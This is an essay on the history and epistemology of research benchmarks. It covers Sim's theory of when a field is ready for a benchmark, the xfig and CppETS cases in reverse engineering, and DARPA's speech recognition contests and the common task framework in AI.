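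R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

For ImageNet, xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This average is a good estimate of the model's error on new data if the test items are independent of the model, drawn at random from a single population, and numerous enough.

ImageNet's users strained the assumption that models are chosen independently of the test data, because they worked with the same data for years and built on whatever had scored well. To measure the harm, Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure and ran the old models on it. The models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their order stayed the same. If reuse had caused the drop, the newest models' scores should have fallen most, but they fell less. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the pictures.

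A broader inference extends ImageNet results to image classification in general. Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet-trained models on other image collections and found almost the same ranking. The absolute scores are much more fragile and can fall sharply after even small changes to the pictures. About 20% of ImageNet's pictures also have more than one plausible label, and when experts allowed several labels per picture, the differences between models shrank. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports claims about which of two models is better at classifying images. The 2015 winner's error rate of 3.57% therefore can't be assumed to hold for photographs in general. Engineers who wanted to know which ideas to adopt arguably needed only the ranking, so here the community's agreement served it well.

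A shared benchmark served sociologists less well in the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. The organisers invited researchers to use a survey that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years to predict how the children were doing at age 15. The entrants submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether someone had lost a job. These results led some researchers to ask whether life outcomes are unpredictable. The entrants' agreement on the tasks and the measure doesn't settle that question. To conclude that the outcomes are unpredictable, researchers would also need to know that the models were varied enough, that there was enough data and that the survey had recorded the things that matter. If a new teacher changed a child's school year and no interviewer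 asked about teachers, no model could have detected the effect.

A software test can mislead even the engineers who chose it. Pugh (2001) complained that researchers had no consensus on how to evaluate work on software design, which made such work hard to publish and fund, and he called for benchmarks as part of the remedy. He also knew of a benchmark that had gone wrong. SPEC's suite for the Java language contained a program called DB that did a lot of useless synchronization, the locking that keeps parallel parts of a program from interfering with one another. Several research papers took up this quirk. But a commentary in Communications of the ACM reports that replacing the program's own sorting routine with a call to the built-in sort function doubled its speed, even with the useless synchronization still in place. The researchers could compare their results on a standard test, but they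 were comparing how well they could speed up a badly written program.

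## When a field is ready for a benchmark

Researchers can choose a benchmark's tasks and scoring rule carefully and still introduce it too soon. Sim thinks a field should meet three conditions before trying to build one, and she gives signs of each that an outsider could look for.

One condition is a minimum level of maturity. The field should have produced many approaches and many implementations of them, so that a benchmark has something to compare. Other researchers should recognise the field as a separate area, and the people in it should think of themselves as members. For example, a linguist who happens to have built a search engine may not care how she ranks among people who build them for a living.

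A field also needs an ethos of collaboration. Sim looks for research networks, regular workshops, and common standards for data, files and papers. Reverse engineering, the study of how existing software fits together, had much of this by about 2000. In *Union Schemas as a Basis for a C++ Extractor*, Dean, Malton and Holt mention considerable work on standard exchange formats, which let one tool read the information another has extracted from a program. Agreeing on a file format gives researchers some practice for agreeing on a benchmark that will rank their work.

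The remaining condition is a tradition of comparison, with accepted ways of validating results, published comparisons and common examples. Reverse engineers had already held one event where researchers tried their tools on the same election software. Others had compared tools that list which functions in a program call which others. According to *Quantitative Results*, a slide from a University of Washington course, no two of these tools extracted the same set of calls from any of the three programs in the comparison. The researchers couldn't tell how close any tool came to the ideal result, because they had no answer key.

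Sim gives no thresholds for these signs, so anyone who applies them to a young field, such as research on making AI systems do what people intend, has to decide how many approaches or workshops are enough. Sim also lists greater collaboration and stronger consensus among the benefits of benchmarking, so if a field has both a benchmark and a lot of collaboration, we can't tell from that alone which came first.

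### Building the test and the agreement together

Sim responds to the circularity by arguing that a field doesn't need full agreement at the start. In her process model, knowledge and consensus "move in lock-step". A few champions begin with a proto-benchmark that has no performance measure yet. Researchers in their network try it on their own tools, then meet to discuss what each tool did well or badly. Laboratory work between meetings improves the tasks, and people can object in each round. The group waits until after these rounds to add measures, use the test in papers and promote it to the wider field. Sim expects this to take many years and several versions.

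The measure comes late because, as Sim warns, measuring a thing often ends up defining it. Suppose a tool reports that one function calls another, but the call sits in code that never runs. Researchers could reasonably count this as correct or as a mistake. If they adopt a score before discussing the question, whoever wrote the scoring script has decided it for them. She accepts "rough and ready" measures at first, including human judgments and approximations. An advantage of these measures is that nobody is likely to treat them as final.

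In *Benchmarking as Empirical Standard in Software Engineering Research*, Hasselbring objects slightly to the emphasis on community and argues that a small group should be free to start a benchmark and offer it to everyone else. This is close to what Sim's champions do, so he and Sim disagree mostly about how soon others must join. A funder can also introduce a test, as the American defence research agency DARPA did with its speech recognition competitions.

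### Six teams and a drawing program

The main example of Sim's process is a workshop she helped to organise in 1999 at CASCON, a Canadian software conference. She and Margaret-Anne Storey invited the builders of program comprehension tools, which help programmers understand unfamiliar code. *A Structured Demonstration of Program Comprehension Tools* (Sim and Storey, 2000) describes the workshop. Five teams brought research or commercial tools, and a sixth, which called itself Red Hack, used only the standard UNIX tools that working programmers already had.

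Each team received the source code of xfig, an open-source drawing program of about 50,000 lines, shortly after 9 a.m. and had until 5 p.m. to work on it. In the scenario, xfig's developers had all left, and a new manager wanted the teams to take over. Each team had to document the program, judge the quality of its design, and do at least one of three maintenance jobs: rearrange a menu, add a new way of drawing arcs, or find out why loading an object from the library crashed the program. Observers with experience as software developers sat with some of the teams as "apprentices" and considered whether they would use the team's tool at work.

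One team was out almost immediately. IBM's Visual Age C++ could read only standard C++, while xfig was in standard C, and both the team and the organisers learned that day that the first language doesn't include all of the second. Most of the others spent hours getting their tools to parse the code, that is, to read it and work out its structure. Their results varied a good deal:

| Team | Main strength of its tools | GOTO statements found | Pages handed in | The library crash |
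|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBS (Waterloo) | Diagrams | 4 | About 6 | Could not reproduce it |
| Rigi (Victoria) | Diagrams | 5 | 3 | Did not complete the task |
| Lemma (IBM) | Searching | 5 | 24 | Identified possible causes |
| TkSee (Ottawa) | Searching | 3 | 3 | Listed files to change, without explanation |
| Red Hack | Standard UNIX tools | 5 | 3 | Fixed it |

A GOTO statement makes a program jump to another place in its code. Of the day's questions, how many GOTO statements there were came about as close as any to having one right answer, but five teams gave three different answers. They disagreed even more about quality. The PBS team thought xfig's subsystems depended too heavily on one another, while the Lemma team thought they were well separated. Red Hack fixed the crash by changing a 55 to a 17, but only after studying the next version of xfig to learn why the change worked.

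Sim and Storey weren't trying to find a winner, and they doubted that one scale could cover tools that worked so differently. They found that every team used grep, a decades-old text search command, or a similar feature in their own tool. The diagram tools did better on documentation and the search tools on maintenance, but both kinds had to improve on what programmers could already do for free. The observer with the Lemma team said he would recommend the tool to his colleagues.

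The organisers had not expected the event to bring the teams together. They had neither encouraged nor forbidden cooperation, and at first the teams competed. Once the teams realised that they all had the same parsing problems, they began to help each other, and at the presentations afterwards there was a lot of laughter about the day's troubles. The Rigi team published its own account, *Analyzing xfig using the Rigi tool suite* (Martin, Wong and colleagues, 2000). Sim and Storey decided that their next event would be about parsing.

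Sim and Storey called the xfig materials a benchmark. By Sim's later definition, the materials were a proto-benchmark because they had no agreed performance measure and only a few teams had used them.

### From xfig to CppETS

The next test was for fact extractors, tools that read source code and produce simple statements about it. *Completeness of a Fact Extractor* (2003) gives the example (call, P, Q), which means that function P calls function Q. Other tools can then search these facts or draw a diagram from them. C++ is hard to extract facts from, and in 2001 Sim, Holt and Easterbrook put together the C++ Extractor Test Suite (CppETS) to measure how accurately and robustly extractors handled it.

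CppETS was much narrower than the xfig demonstration. It posed specific questions about small pieces of code and supplied official answers, whereas the xfig demonstration asked for a day's work on a real application. One test dealt with macros, which are names that the compiler replaces with other text before it does anything else. *Acacia results*, a set of answers for one of the extractors, shows how the scoring worked. When only a macro called TRIGGER was defined, the official count was apparently five. The extractor listed six because it included a macro that the key left out, and *Acacia results* still treats its answers as correct. Sim's advice to designers includes the question of whether "close" counts, which arose here for a piece of code with only half a dozen macros.

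Four teams ran the suite on their extractors (cppx, the Rigi C++ parser, TkSee/SN and Acacia's Ccia) and reported their results at a workshop. Sim and colleagues write that the results matched the teams' experience with their tools, and conclude that CppETS had good external validity, meaning its results hold outside the test. The participants agreed that CppETS was an important contribution. Version 1.1 followed in 2002 for the International Workshop on Program Comprehension, with its materials hosted at the University of Victoria instead of on Sim's own pages in Toronto.

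Godfrey (2002), a participant at that workshop, was less sure of the suite. In *Acacia and CppETS*, he thought surveying C++ extractors was a good idea but called CppETS "not systematic in its approach". He suggested working out which features of C++ are hard for an extractor, such as classes that inherit from several others, and wondered whether the suite should look more like compiler test suites. He also asked his colleagues what they most wanted to find out. His question was about the motivating comparison, which comes first in Sim's model, but he asked it after one full round of testing.

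### How much the case can support

Sim, Easterbrook and Holt (2003) present reverse engineering as a field where they successfully used benchmarks to advance research. This claim is somewhat weaker than it appears, because the xfig test and CppETS are two of the seven benchmarks that Sim examined for common features when she developed the theory, so it is unsurprising that they fit it. An independent test would need a benchmark she hadn't examined or, better, two similar fields of which only one had adopted a benchmark.

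The community was also small, and the roles overlapped. Holt helped design CppETS and develop cppx, one of the four extractors it tested. Godfrey, who reported on Acacia, worked at the University of Waterloo, where the PBS team had come from. Rigi and TkSee appeared in both events. The participants' approval is therefore weak evidence that the wider field accepted the test, though none of this suggests that anyone cheated. The claim of external validity has a similar weakness, because a test whose results match what the tool builders already believed may be accurate, or it may miss the same things they do.

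The case supports Sim's claim that the benefits come from the process of benchmarking and not from the finished test. The teams became friendlier and found a common problem in 1999, when they had no performance measure. The parsing trouble then became the subject of the next test, much as the lock-step model describes. But the benefits are harder to credit to a benchmark that puts a paradigm into practice, because by Sim's definition there was no benchmark yet. The teams might have bonded just as well by working on any difficult program in the same room.

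### Qualities that conflict

Sim lists seven properties of a good benchmark. It should be accessible, so that anyone can obtain and use the materials, and it should not require too much time or equipment. The instructions should be clear. The tasks should be relevant to what users actually do and solvable with existing tools. The benchmark should also be portable, so that it works for different kinds of tools without favouring one, and scalable, so that it suits both early prototypes and mature products.

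Other lists differ a little. Hasselbring reports that the database researcher Jim Gray asked for relevance, portability, scalability and simplicity. Industrial consortia care more about fairness and verifiable results, as one would expect where companies use the scores to sell machines. BetterBench, a framework for assessing AI benchmarks, has 46 criteria.

No benchmark can have all of these qualities in full. Sim notes that a suite of several programs represents the field better than a single program does, but takes longer to use, so fewer people will use it. On the xfig day, the test was realistic because it used a real 50,000-line application, but largely for the same reason, most of the research tools spent hours just loading it. One participant complained that a single day was too short for the research tools to show their value, and Sim and Storey agreed. A toy program would have loaded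 in minutes but shown little about how the tools handle real software.

CppETS, by contrast, used small tests that took little effort to run and mostly had definite right answers, but a tool could pass them and still fail on a large application. Automation can ease this conflict, since a long suite can run overnight. It helps much less when the task requires a person to understand a program.

Portability also caused trouble. The organisers had looked for a program in a language that all the teams could handle, but their choice still excluded Visual Age. A trial run, which they hadn't done, might have revealed the mismatch. Sim and Storey also regretted not doing one because it would have shown that they needed a harder task to separate the teams.

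### The danger of committing too early

Sim lists several dangers of benchmarking, including committing to a benchmark too early, overfitting (tuning a system to the test at the expense of general performance), and "benchmarketing" wars, in which competitors use scores as advertising. She also warns that a benchmark can temporarily close off other directions of research.

The early history of electricity shows how a benchmark adopted too early could hold back a more fruitful idea. Suppose that in 1730 the electricians of Europe had agreed to judge each other's work by how strongly a rubbed glass tube could attract bits of paper. Even with fair judging, the group that studied attraction would have done well, while those who thought of electricity as a fluid running through conductors would have come last because they were working on a different question. Some of them might have given up or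 switched to making better tubes. But their line of thought led to the Leyden jar, and so to the problem that made Franklin's reputation.

Scores would not have revealed the mistake. The tubes would have kept improving every year, and the electricians would have had good reason to think they were making progress. A mature field can make the same mistake, but its members know more about which differences matter and have other evidence to compare with the scores.

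Waiting to create a benchmark can also do harm, because without a common test, each group can choose the example that makes its own method look good. In *Towards a software evolution benchmark*, Demeyer, Mens and Wermelinger (2001) complained that case studies in research on how software changes over time too often used one small toy example chosen to favour the technique. They wanted a representative set of cases, and hoped that proposing one would start the field toward consensus.

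These researchers belonged to the network that Sim later addressed in her talk. She thought they already had champions, regular meetings and money for laboratory work. She advised them to start with a proto-benchmark rather than wait until they agreed, use it to learn about each other's research, and add the measures later. Postponing the measures limits the damage from a bad choice, because nobody can claim to be ahead on a test that has no score.

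### Is partial consensus enough?

Pugh (2001) observed in *Evaluating Research on Software Design and Productivity* that leading programming language conferences published very little about design but plenty of papers on making programs run 1–4% faster, which reviewers found easier to judge. Experiments with programmers could show whether a design was better, but they are difficult and expensive, and requiring one for every paper would have driven people out of the field. He would therefore settle for challenge problems and "(partial) consensus" alongside the benchmarks he wanted.

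One of Pugh's own tools illustrates the problem. In Java, two objects that count as equal must also have the same hash code, a number that programs use to find objects quickly. Pugh wrote a checker for this rule and found a number of violations in the libraries published by Sun, the company behind Java. The tool was clearly useful, but measuring the share of errors such a tool misses would require knowing every error in the code, which nobody does. If researchers insisted on a complete measure before accepting this kind of work, they might never accept any.

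Pugh also wanted people to stop treating the benchmark's code as fixed. He argued that a tool that shows a programmer how to halve a program's running time is worth more than one that automatically improves it by 15%, yet the usual tests measured only the second kind because they didn't allow changes to the program.

In 2008, Runeson and colleagues raised a doubt about benchmarks for software testing that more consensus would not remove. They asked what question a benchmark of testing techniques is supposed to answer. A company wants to know whether one technique will work better than another on its own software. That depends on factors such as the programming language, the size of the system, the kinds of defects in it, how often the code changes and how skilled the testers are, and no single benchmark can cover all that variation.

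The textbook solution is random sampling. An opinion poll can represent a whole country because the pollster draws people at random from a known population. Runeson and colleagues considered this desirable for software but impractical, and observed that researchers mostly chose test programs because they were available. They suggested treating a benchmark as a set of chosen cases instead, like a car crash test. Engineers drive the car into a barrier at 64 km/h, rather than sampling from all the crashes on the roads, and treat the result as informative about one typical kind of accident. These tests have pushed manufacturers to build safer cars.

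Pugh was worried about reviewers, who have to decide whether an idea deserves publication, while Runeson was worried about engineers, who have to decide what to use. For a reviewer, a test that half the field accepts is much better than none. How many researchers accept the test hardly matters to an engineer whose software isn't like the programs in it. A benchmark could therefore be useful to reviewers long before it was useful to engineers. The risk is that after a few years of published rankings, people forget that only part of the field had agreed on the test.

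Some of Runeson's proposals would reduce that risk. Under them, researchers would compare only methods with similar claimed benefits, describe the test cases, defects and working environment as well as the programs, and combine benchmark results with case studies from real workplaces. These are good rules for a field whose researchers can't yet say what their test programs represent.

### What became of the challenge

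Sim and colleagues challenged software engineers to become more scientific and cohesive by defining benchmarks together. Small, Ghosh and colleagues made an early measurement of the room for improvement in a neighbouring field, research on operating systems and other computer systems. Their paper, *Does Systems Research Measure Up?*, covered 235 papers from ten conferences held between 1991 and 1996. Those papers reported 1,163 experiments, 81% of which used an ad hoc test instead of a standard one. SPEC's benchmarks accounted for 7.1% of the measurements, and no other standard test reached 3%.

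Many of these researchers were trying to measure the same thing, such as the time a program needs to make the simplest possible request to the operating system. Some tests repeatedly asked for the program's own identification number, but certain systems store the answer, so only the first request reaches the operating system. The lmbench test suite avoided this problem by writing one byte to a special file that discards everything, but Linux recognises that file at an earlier stage than FreeBSD does, so the two systems do different amounts of work. Two papers could therefore report the same measurement using different tests, and nobody could compare their results.

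Sim's prerequisites may be necessary for a benchmark, but the survey also suggests that a field can meet most of them and still make little use of the benchmarks it has. Systems research in the 1990s was a recognised area with established conferences, many competing designs and several standard tests ready for use. Yet papers at the prestigious Symposium on Operating Systems Principles used standard tests only 13% of the time, compared with 23% at the USENIX conferences, which were considered less prestigious.

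By 2021, eighteen years later, the challenge had still not led to agreed rules for benchmarking in software engineering. ACM SIGSOFT's *Empirical Standards* are checklists of what a good study should contain, for use by authors and reviewers, with one for each common research method. Hasselbring pointed out that the standard for engineering research called for comparing inventions with state-of-the-art benchmarks, but that no checklist covered benchmarking itself, although one covered simulation. He offered to draft one for benchmarking if the participants at a workshop agreed that the field needed it.

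ACM SIGSOFT now offers 19 standards. Even a checklist for benchmarking covers only how to run and report such a study, not which benchmark to use. Software engineers have since gained at least one benchmark that nearly everyone in the area knows, but it came from language model researchers. It is called SWE-bench, and it tests whether AI systems can fix real problems in open-source programs.

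## Benchmarks introduced before a field agrees: artificial intelligence after 1985

SWE-bench came from artificial intelligence, a field that relies on benchmarks far more than software engineering does. The field adopted them in the late 1980s, while its leading researchers still disagreed about what they were trying to build. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks let the field advance without settling what intelligence is. If they are right, a community doesn't have to agree before a benchmark can help it.

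### Organic and formal evaluation

Koch and Peterson start by noting that a paper may pass peer review and still turn out to be fragile, or too unimportant for anyone to build on. They call the slow sorting of claims, from peer review onwards, *organic evaluation*. Organisationally, it is decentralised, since three to five reviewers decide whether a journal should publish a paper and each researcher then decides whether to use it. Epistemically, people accept or reject a claim on the basis of many values, such as novelty, robustness and cost. Technically, it depends on new methods spreading unevenly between laboratories, which can take years. Franklin's theory of the Leyden jar won followers in roughly this way, without a committee scoring it against Nollet's.

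In *formal evaluation*, a central body judges the work. It chooses one or a few values, such as accuracy or safety, and standardises the procedure so that losers can't easily blame the test conditions. Clinical trials evaluate drugs this way. The results come quickly and outsiders can understand them, but researchers lose some freedom to decide what counts as good work.

Most sciences evaluate work through both gradual peer judgment and formal tests. A microbiologist may study a class of bacteria for years while her colleagues slowly form a view of the work, but once somebody turns it into a treatment, doctors soon need a clear answer about whether it works. In Koch and Peterson's account, AI was unusual because it had formal tests without a settled basic science to support them.

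Formal and organic evaluation overlap, because researchers still have to choose which formal test to use. Computer vision researchers moved from PASCAL VOC to ImageNet through many separate decisions about what to work on, which fits Koch and Peterson's definition of organic evaluation.

### What the interviews and archives can show

Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, including the managers at DARPA and NIST who had introduced the tests and people who had developed statistical methods at Bell Labs and the research company BBN. Many leaders of early AI had died, so for that period Koch and Peterson relied on former doctoral students and on documents such as the papers of Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems. They also tracked research topics across 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences.

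The managers are good sources on why they wanted the tests but weaker ones on whether the tests worked, because after more than thirty years everybody knows which side won. John Makhoul, one of the speech researchers Koch and Peterson quote most, helped build the winning system. The paper counts can't be used to correct for this, since they begin in 1993, six years after the first contest. But documents from 1987 survive, and they complicate the story in several places.

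### Rival schools and little supervision

AI researchers date their field's beginning to a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wanted programs that solved problems as people do, with rules of thumb. John McCarthy favored formal logic, and Marvin Minsky expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt was building artificial neural networks. A result that impressed one school could mean little to another. If a program proved a theorem in a way no human would think of, McCarthy might have been delighted, while Simon might have objected that it didn't reason as people do. They couldn't settle the disagreement by looking at real minds, because psychologists and neuroscientists understood those too poorly.

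The computers of the time were also too weak to test the theories on large problems. Researchers demonstrated their programs on "toy problems", such as stacking virtual blocks, and success on these seldom carried over to harder ones. A program that looks ten moves ahead with three choices at each move has 59,049 sequences to check. With thirty choices at each move, about what a chess player faces, it has roughly 590 trillion.

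DARPA, the field's main funder, asked for little in return. It granted MIT 2.2 million dollars in 1963, and its computing director, J.C.R. Licklider, believed in funding people rather than projects. Older language researchers interviewed for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) remembered this as "patient money" and recalled that a demonstration succeeded if the audience had never seen a machine do the same thing. Koch and Peterson quote a DARPA-commissioned history which says that programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. Researchers had an understanding that they wouldn't embarrass one another in front of managers, so managers watched speakers for sweating and nervousness.

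In his 1984 address as president of the field's American association, McCarthy called for better standards. By then companies were investing heavily in expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules supplied by human experts. These systems could use only the information people had entered. One medical program diagnosed a man with a disease of the female reproductive system because nobody had entered the connection between the disease and the patient's sex. When expert systems disappointed their buyers in the late 1980s, start-ups closed, grants became scarce and researchers left for industry.

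Koch and Peterson blame much of this collapse on the lack of evaluation. They also mention unsolved technical problems and cheap personal computers, which undercut the market for expert systems. A reliable benchmark in 1975 would have exposed the programs' weaknesses sooner, but it's not clear that it would have made the programs any better. A later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes early AI as a discipline with weak organic evaluation. This seems fairer than "protoscience", since the early researchers had journals, conferences and critics.

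### The speech tests of 1987 and 1988

In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, published a letter comparing the appeal of speech recognition to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline or extracting gold from the sea. Most funding for the field then disappeared until the mid-1980s. In 1985, according to Koch and Peterson, the DARPA programme manager Allen Sears proposed a competition in which each group would transcribe recordings it had never encountered. The most accurate group would win the grant, and every group would have to share its methods. The arrangement became known as the *common task framework*, though its critics called it a "bake-off".

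The first contest was between a rule-based system and a statistical one. The program from Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University turned audio into candidate speech sounds, then looked for words that fitted them. Its dictionary drew on more than 150 pronunciation rules. One rule allowed "Columbia" to have four syllables, or three if the speaker hurries the ending.

BBN used a *hidden Markov model*, which treats speech as a sequence of hidden states, each of which produces various sounds with certain probabilities. A computer estimates the probabilities from recordings. Given a stretch of sound A, the program searches for the string of words W that makes this product largest:

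P(A | W) × P(W)

Here P(A | W) is the probability of hearing those sounds if somebody says those words, and P(W) is the probability that somebody says them. "Four ships" and "for ships" sound almost the same, so P(A | W) is nearly equal for both, and the program has to choose the phrase that is more likely in that sentence.

According to Koch and Peterson, the statistical model won narrowly in 1987, to general surprise. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical model won decisively. Makhoul told Koch and Peterson that linguists had until then derided such models as "dumb engineering".

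The proceedings of a DARPA workshop held in San Diego in March 1987, *Speech Recognition* (1987), include the test procedures, which David Pallett wrote at the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). Each system was to process 100 sentences from a task with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. BBN's sentences came from four speakers, and its program had already trained on each speaker's voice. Carnegie Mellon's came from ten speakers, in a set meant for programs that had not trained on the speakers they were tested on. BBN had its results ready for the meeting, and Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later. BBN had the easier task, so if this is the 1987 contest that Koch and Peterson mean, a narrow lead would be very weak evidence of which approach was better.

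The rules were loose in other ways too. Each group could use its own scoring software. BBN's staff had written the 2,200 sentences from which Pallett drew the test. Both groups had the whole list, so some of the grammars that guided the programs fitted the test sentences in advance. Pallett acknowledged this and warned that anyone who kept rerunning the same sentences to try different settings would in effect be training on the test.

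Even the performance measure had a hole in it. The groups had to report the percentage of spoken words that their programs recognised, but they could choose whether to report words that the programs had added. Suppose someone says "show all ships in Bering Strait" and the program writes "show all the ships in Bering Strait". It has recognised six words out of six, or 100%. The usual word error rate counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I) against the number of words spoken (N):

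(S + D + I) / N

By that rule the program has an error rate of one in six, or about 17%. Pallett's plan did catch the mistake at the sentence level, because a sentence with an extra word counted as wrong.

Better evidence soon followed. In *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system*, Kubala, Chow and colleagues (1988) reported that BBN's program, after training on 28 minutes of speech from each of eight speakers, had an average word error rate of 1.4% with one of three grammars. By 1988 Kai-Fu Lee, a student of Reddy's, had built a hidden Markov system at Carnegie Mellon itself. Statistical systems then led the DARPA tests for years. Koch and Peterson are therefore right that the statistical approach came out ahead, although the first round was weaker evidence than the story suggests.

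The winning idea was to estimate probabilities from data, and a team could do that while still using some of what linguists had taught it. BBN's own project report lists pronunciation rules among the kinds of knowledge that can improve accuracy, so "statistics beat rules" is a bit too simple.

### How unready was speech recognition?

By Sim's three signs, speech recognition was fairly ready. It had many approaches and working implementations, and according to the Bell Labs survey *A Perspective on Speech Recognition* (1990), people had used the technology for specific, well-designed applications since the late 1970s. Nine organisations presented their progress in San Diego, at a workshop that met twice a year. They already shared a database, which Texas Instruments had recorded and the Bureau distributed. The field also had some tradition of comparison. Pallett had published an article on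 assessing speech recognisers in 1985, and developers could already test their programs on a set of 20 words and the letters of the alphabet.

DARPA wanted the test and also ran the workshops and the database, so the collaboration wasn't independent of its funder. But Sim asks only whether a field collaborates, and collaboration prompted by a funder still counts.

The two groups did not agree on theory. Carnegie Mellon's researchers thought that a program could find the right words without a restrictive grammar if it transcribed the speech sounds accurately enough. BBN's researchers relied on probabilities that a computer had calculated from recordings. Sim's three signs don't require agreement on theory, so the case doesn't refute them. It is harder to reconcile with her claim that a benchmark puts a paradigm into practice, because the same kind of test served both groups.

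The groups could manage without a common theory because they had an answer key. Anyone who hears and reads English can usually write down what a speaker said. The groups still needed conventions, such as counting "Hong Kong" as one word, "Bering Strait" as two and the year 1987 as three. But nobody's theory of language depended on these decisions, so researchers could accept them without changing their views.

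Early AI had no comparable benchmark. Simon and McCarthy could not have written an answer key for intelligence, because they would have disagreed about the answers. DARPA's researchers faced a milder version of this problem when they tried to extend scoring from transcription to understanding. Participants at a 1989 workshop found formal evaluation of language processing hard to achieve.

The counter-case has a gap, because AI as a whole couldn't agree, but the benchmark was for speech recognition, where people did agree on what a right answer looked like. Koch and Peterson would probably accept much of this, since they say that DARPA divided large problems into attainable, measurable tasks. Benchmarking therefore didn't show that a field can do without consensus, because it moved money and people towards problems on which the necessary consensus was easy to reach.

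### What the funder's authority could do

DARPA's power clearly replaced the need for researchers to agree on the right comparison. Freiesleben and Zezulka write that the agency had the authority and resources to make the common task framework the norm in AI research. It chose the problems, invited companies to compete with universities and offered cash. In Sim's terms, the funder supplied the motivating comparison. Mark Liberman, a linguist who had worked at Bell Labs, told Koch and Peterson that one colleague compared the experience to being back in first grade. But researchers were short of money, so they took part.

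Authority played a smaller part in settling the performance measure. A draft on evaluation dates from December 1985. Annotated copies went round several laboratories in June 1986, and that summer Pallett discussed them with people from Carnegie Mellon, BBN, Dragon Systems, MIT and Texas Instruments. He circulated a new draft in August, and the groups debated it at their autumn meeting. The conventions about words drew on material from both contestants and from Texas Instruments. The workshop's organiser described the March 1987 results as only a "dress rehearsal". This looks a lot like Sim's process, in which the test and the agreement develop together, but it took about fifteen months rather than the many years she expected. A deadline from the funders may explain the speed.

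Machine learning, another part of AI, got its benchmarks without any such order. Its researchers had held their own workshops since 1981. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), they needed better tests by the late 1980s, and a graduate student named David Aha put several datasets on a server from which anybody could copy them. His UCI repository became a standard means of comparing learning algorithms. Aha had no authority to make his colleagues use the datasets, but they did because the datasets were convenient and others were using them. This suggests that a funder can speed up a field's acceptance of benchmarks but isn't necessary.

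### Pacifying a dispute

*State-of-the-Art* (Campolo, 2025) hypothesizes that benchmarks in machine learning may "pacify" a conflict without necessarily resolving it. Campolo calls this process *normalizing research*, a play on Kuhn's normal science. Kuhn thought that scientists work on puzzles in peace because they share a paradigm. Campolo suggests that conflict was the usual state of affairs in AI, and that benchmarks gave researchers puzzles to work on while their theoretical disagreements remained.

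A linguist in 1988 might have thought that a speech recogniser should rest on knowledge of how people produce and hear speech. After BBN's victory, she could no longer win a contest with this approach, and arguing for it became a poor use of her time. The victory didn't show that she was wrong about people, though, since human listeners may well do something quite unlike a hidden Markov model.

Rule-based and statistical researchers had disagreed about which kind of program would transcribe speech better, and the tests settled that narrower question by the early 1990s. Whether "pacify" is the right word therefore depends on which disagreement we mean. One way to find out would be to ask the researchers who lost whether they changed their minds or just moved on to other questions. Campolo's article is a short commentary and doesn't attempt such a study. Lee's system does show that Carnegie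 Mellon, at least, adopted the winning method.

Campolo explains the origin of the tests using the historian Theodore Porter's argument in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that professionals adopt quantitative rules when outsiders distrust their judgement. In Porter's example, the US Army Corps of Engineers had no natural preference for cost-benefit analysis and took it up only when political pressure and administrative conflict put its expertise in doubt. Speech researchers were in a similar position after Pierce called some of them untrustworthy in his letter. An abstract for a talk by Liberman at the 2011 annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science supports this reading, since it describes the tests as having begun as insurance against fraud.

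The thesis that benchmarks come from distrustful outsiders fits DARPA's managers very well. Managers who could judge a project only by how nervous the speaker looked had good reason to want a numerical score. The thesis fits other cases less well. McCarthy was as much an insider as anyone in AI, and he asked for stricter standards a year before Sears proposed his competition. Aha's repository doesn't seem to have needed a distrustful outsider. Pierce's letter appeared sixteen years before Sears's proposal, so distrust alone can't explain why the tests came when they did.

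Distrust also doesn't explain why researchers came to like the tests. Campolo reports a 2015 talk in which Liberman recalled that people who had objected to being ranked were soon testing their own programs as often as they could. They would change something, run the test and see whether their score went up. Liberman compared this to gambling and called the repeated cycles of training and testing "addictive". This is one insider's memory, but it is easy to believe, and it matters for the theory of readiness because it means that researchers can become committed to a benchmark by using it. But as Pallett had foreseen in 1987, a good score means less the more often people test on the same sentences.

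A benchmark can apparently create some of the agreement that it was thought to require. Speech researchers who had disliked the scoring came to rely on it, and then most of them converged on one method. But accepting a benchmark doesn't always lead researchers to converge on a method. Through the 1990s and 2000s, machine learning researchers widely accepted accuracy on shared datasets as a measure, yet they divided their efforts among decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines, neural networks and other families. Koch and Peterson give two reasons. The families were about equally accurate with the data and computers then available. Researchers also still cared about things other than final accuracy, and often published *learning curves*, which plot a program's accuracy against the number of examples it has trained on. A program that learned quickly from few examples could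 look good on such a plot even if another program had the best final score.

This long period of variety suggests that a shared test need not lead to a shared approach. Researchers seem to converge only when one approach is well ahead, as hidden Markov models were in speech recognition and deep learning was after 2012.

### Computing power, data and money

The simplest rival explanation is that statistical methods became dominant because computers had become fast enough to run them. Hidden Markov models dated from the 1960s, but Makhoul thinks people dismissed them largely because computers were too slow, and digital recordings too scarce, to train models with so many parameters. By 1987 both problems had eased. IBM's speech group under Frederick Jelinek had been developing statistical recognisers since the 1970s without a DARPA contest to motivate it, so the field might have adopted these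 methods anyway.

Data is harder to treat as a separate cause. The programme that ran the tests also supplied the recordings that contestants used to train their systems, so crediting the data instead of the benchmarks separates two parts of the same effort.

DARPA had already supported AI generously for more than two decades without comparable progress, so funding alone can't explain the later gains, though it may still have been necessary. According to a preview of their article in Interactive AI Magazine, Liberman and Charles Wayne, who ran DARPA's speech programme after Sears, credit clear numerical objectives, several years of steady funding, the common task method, larger datasets and faster computers. They don't try to separate these causes. Even Wayne, who had good reason to think well of DARPA's methods, doesn't give the benchmark sole credit.

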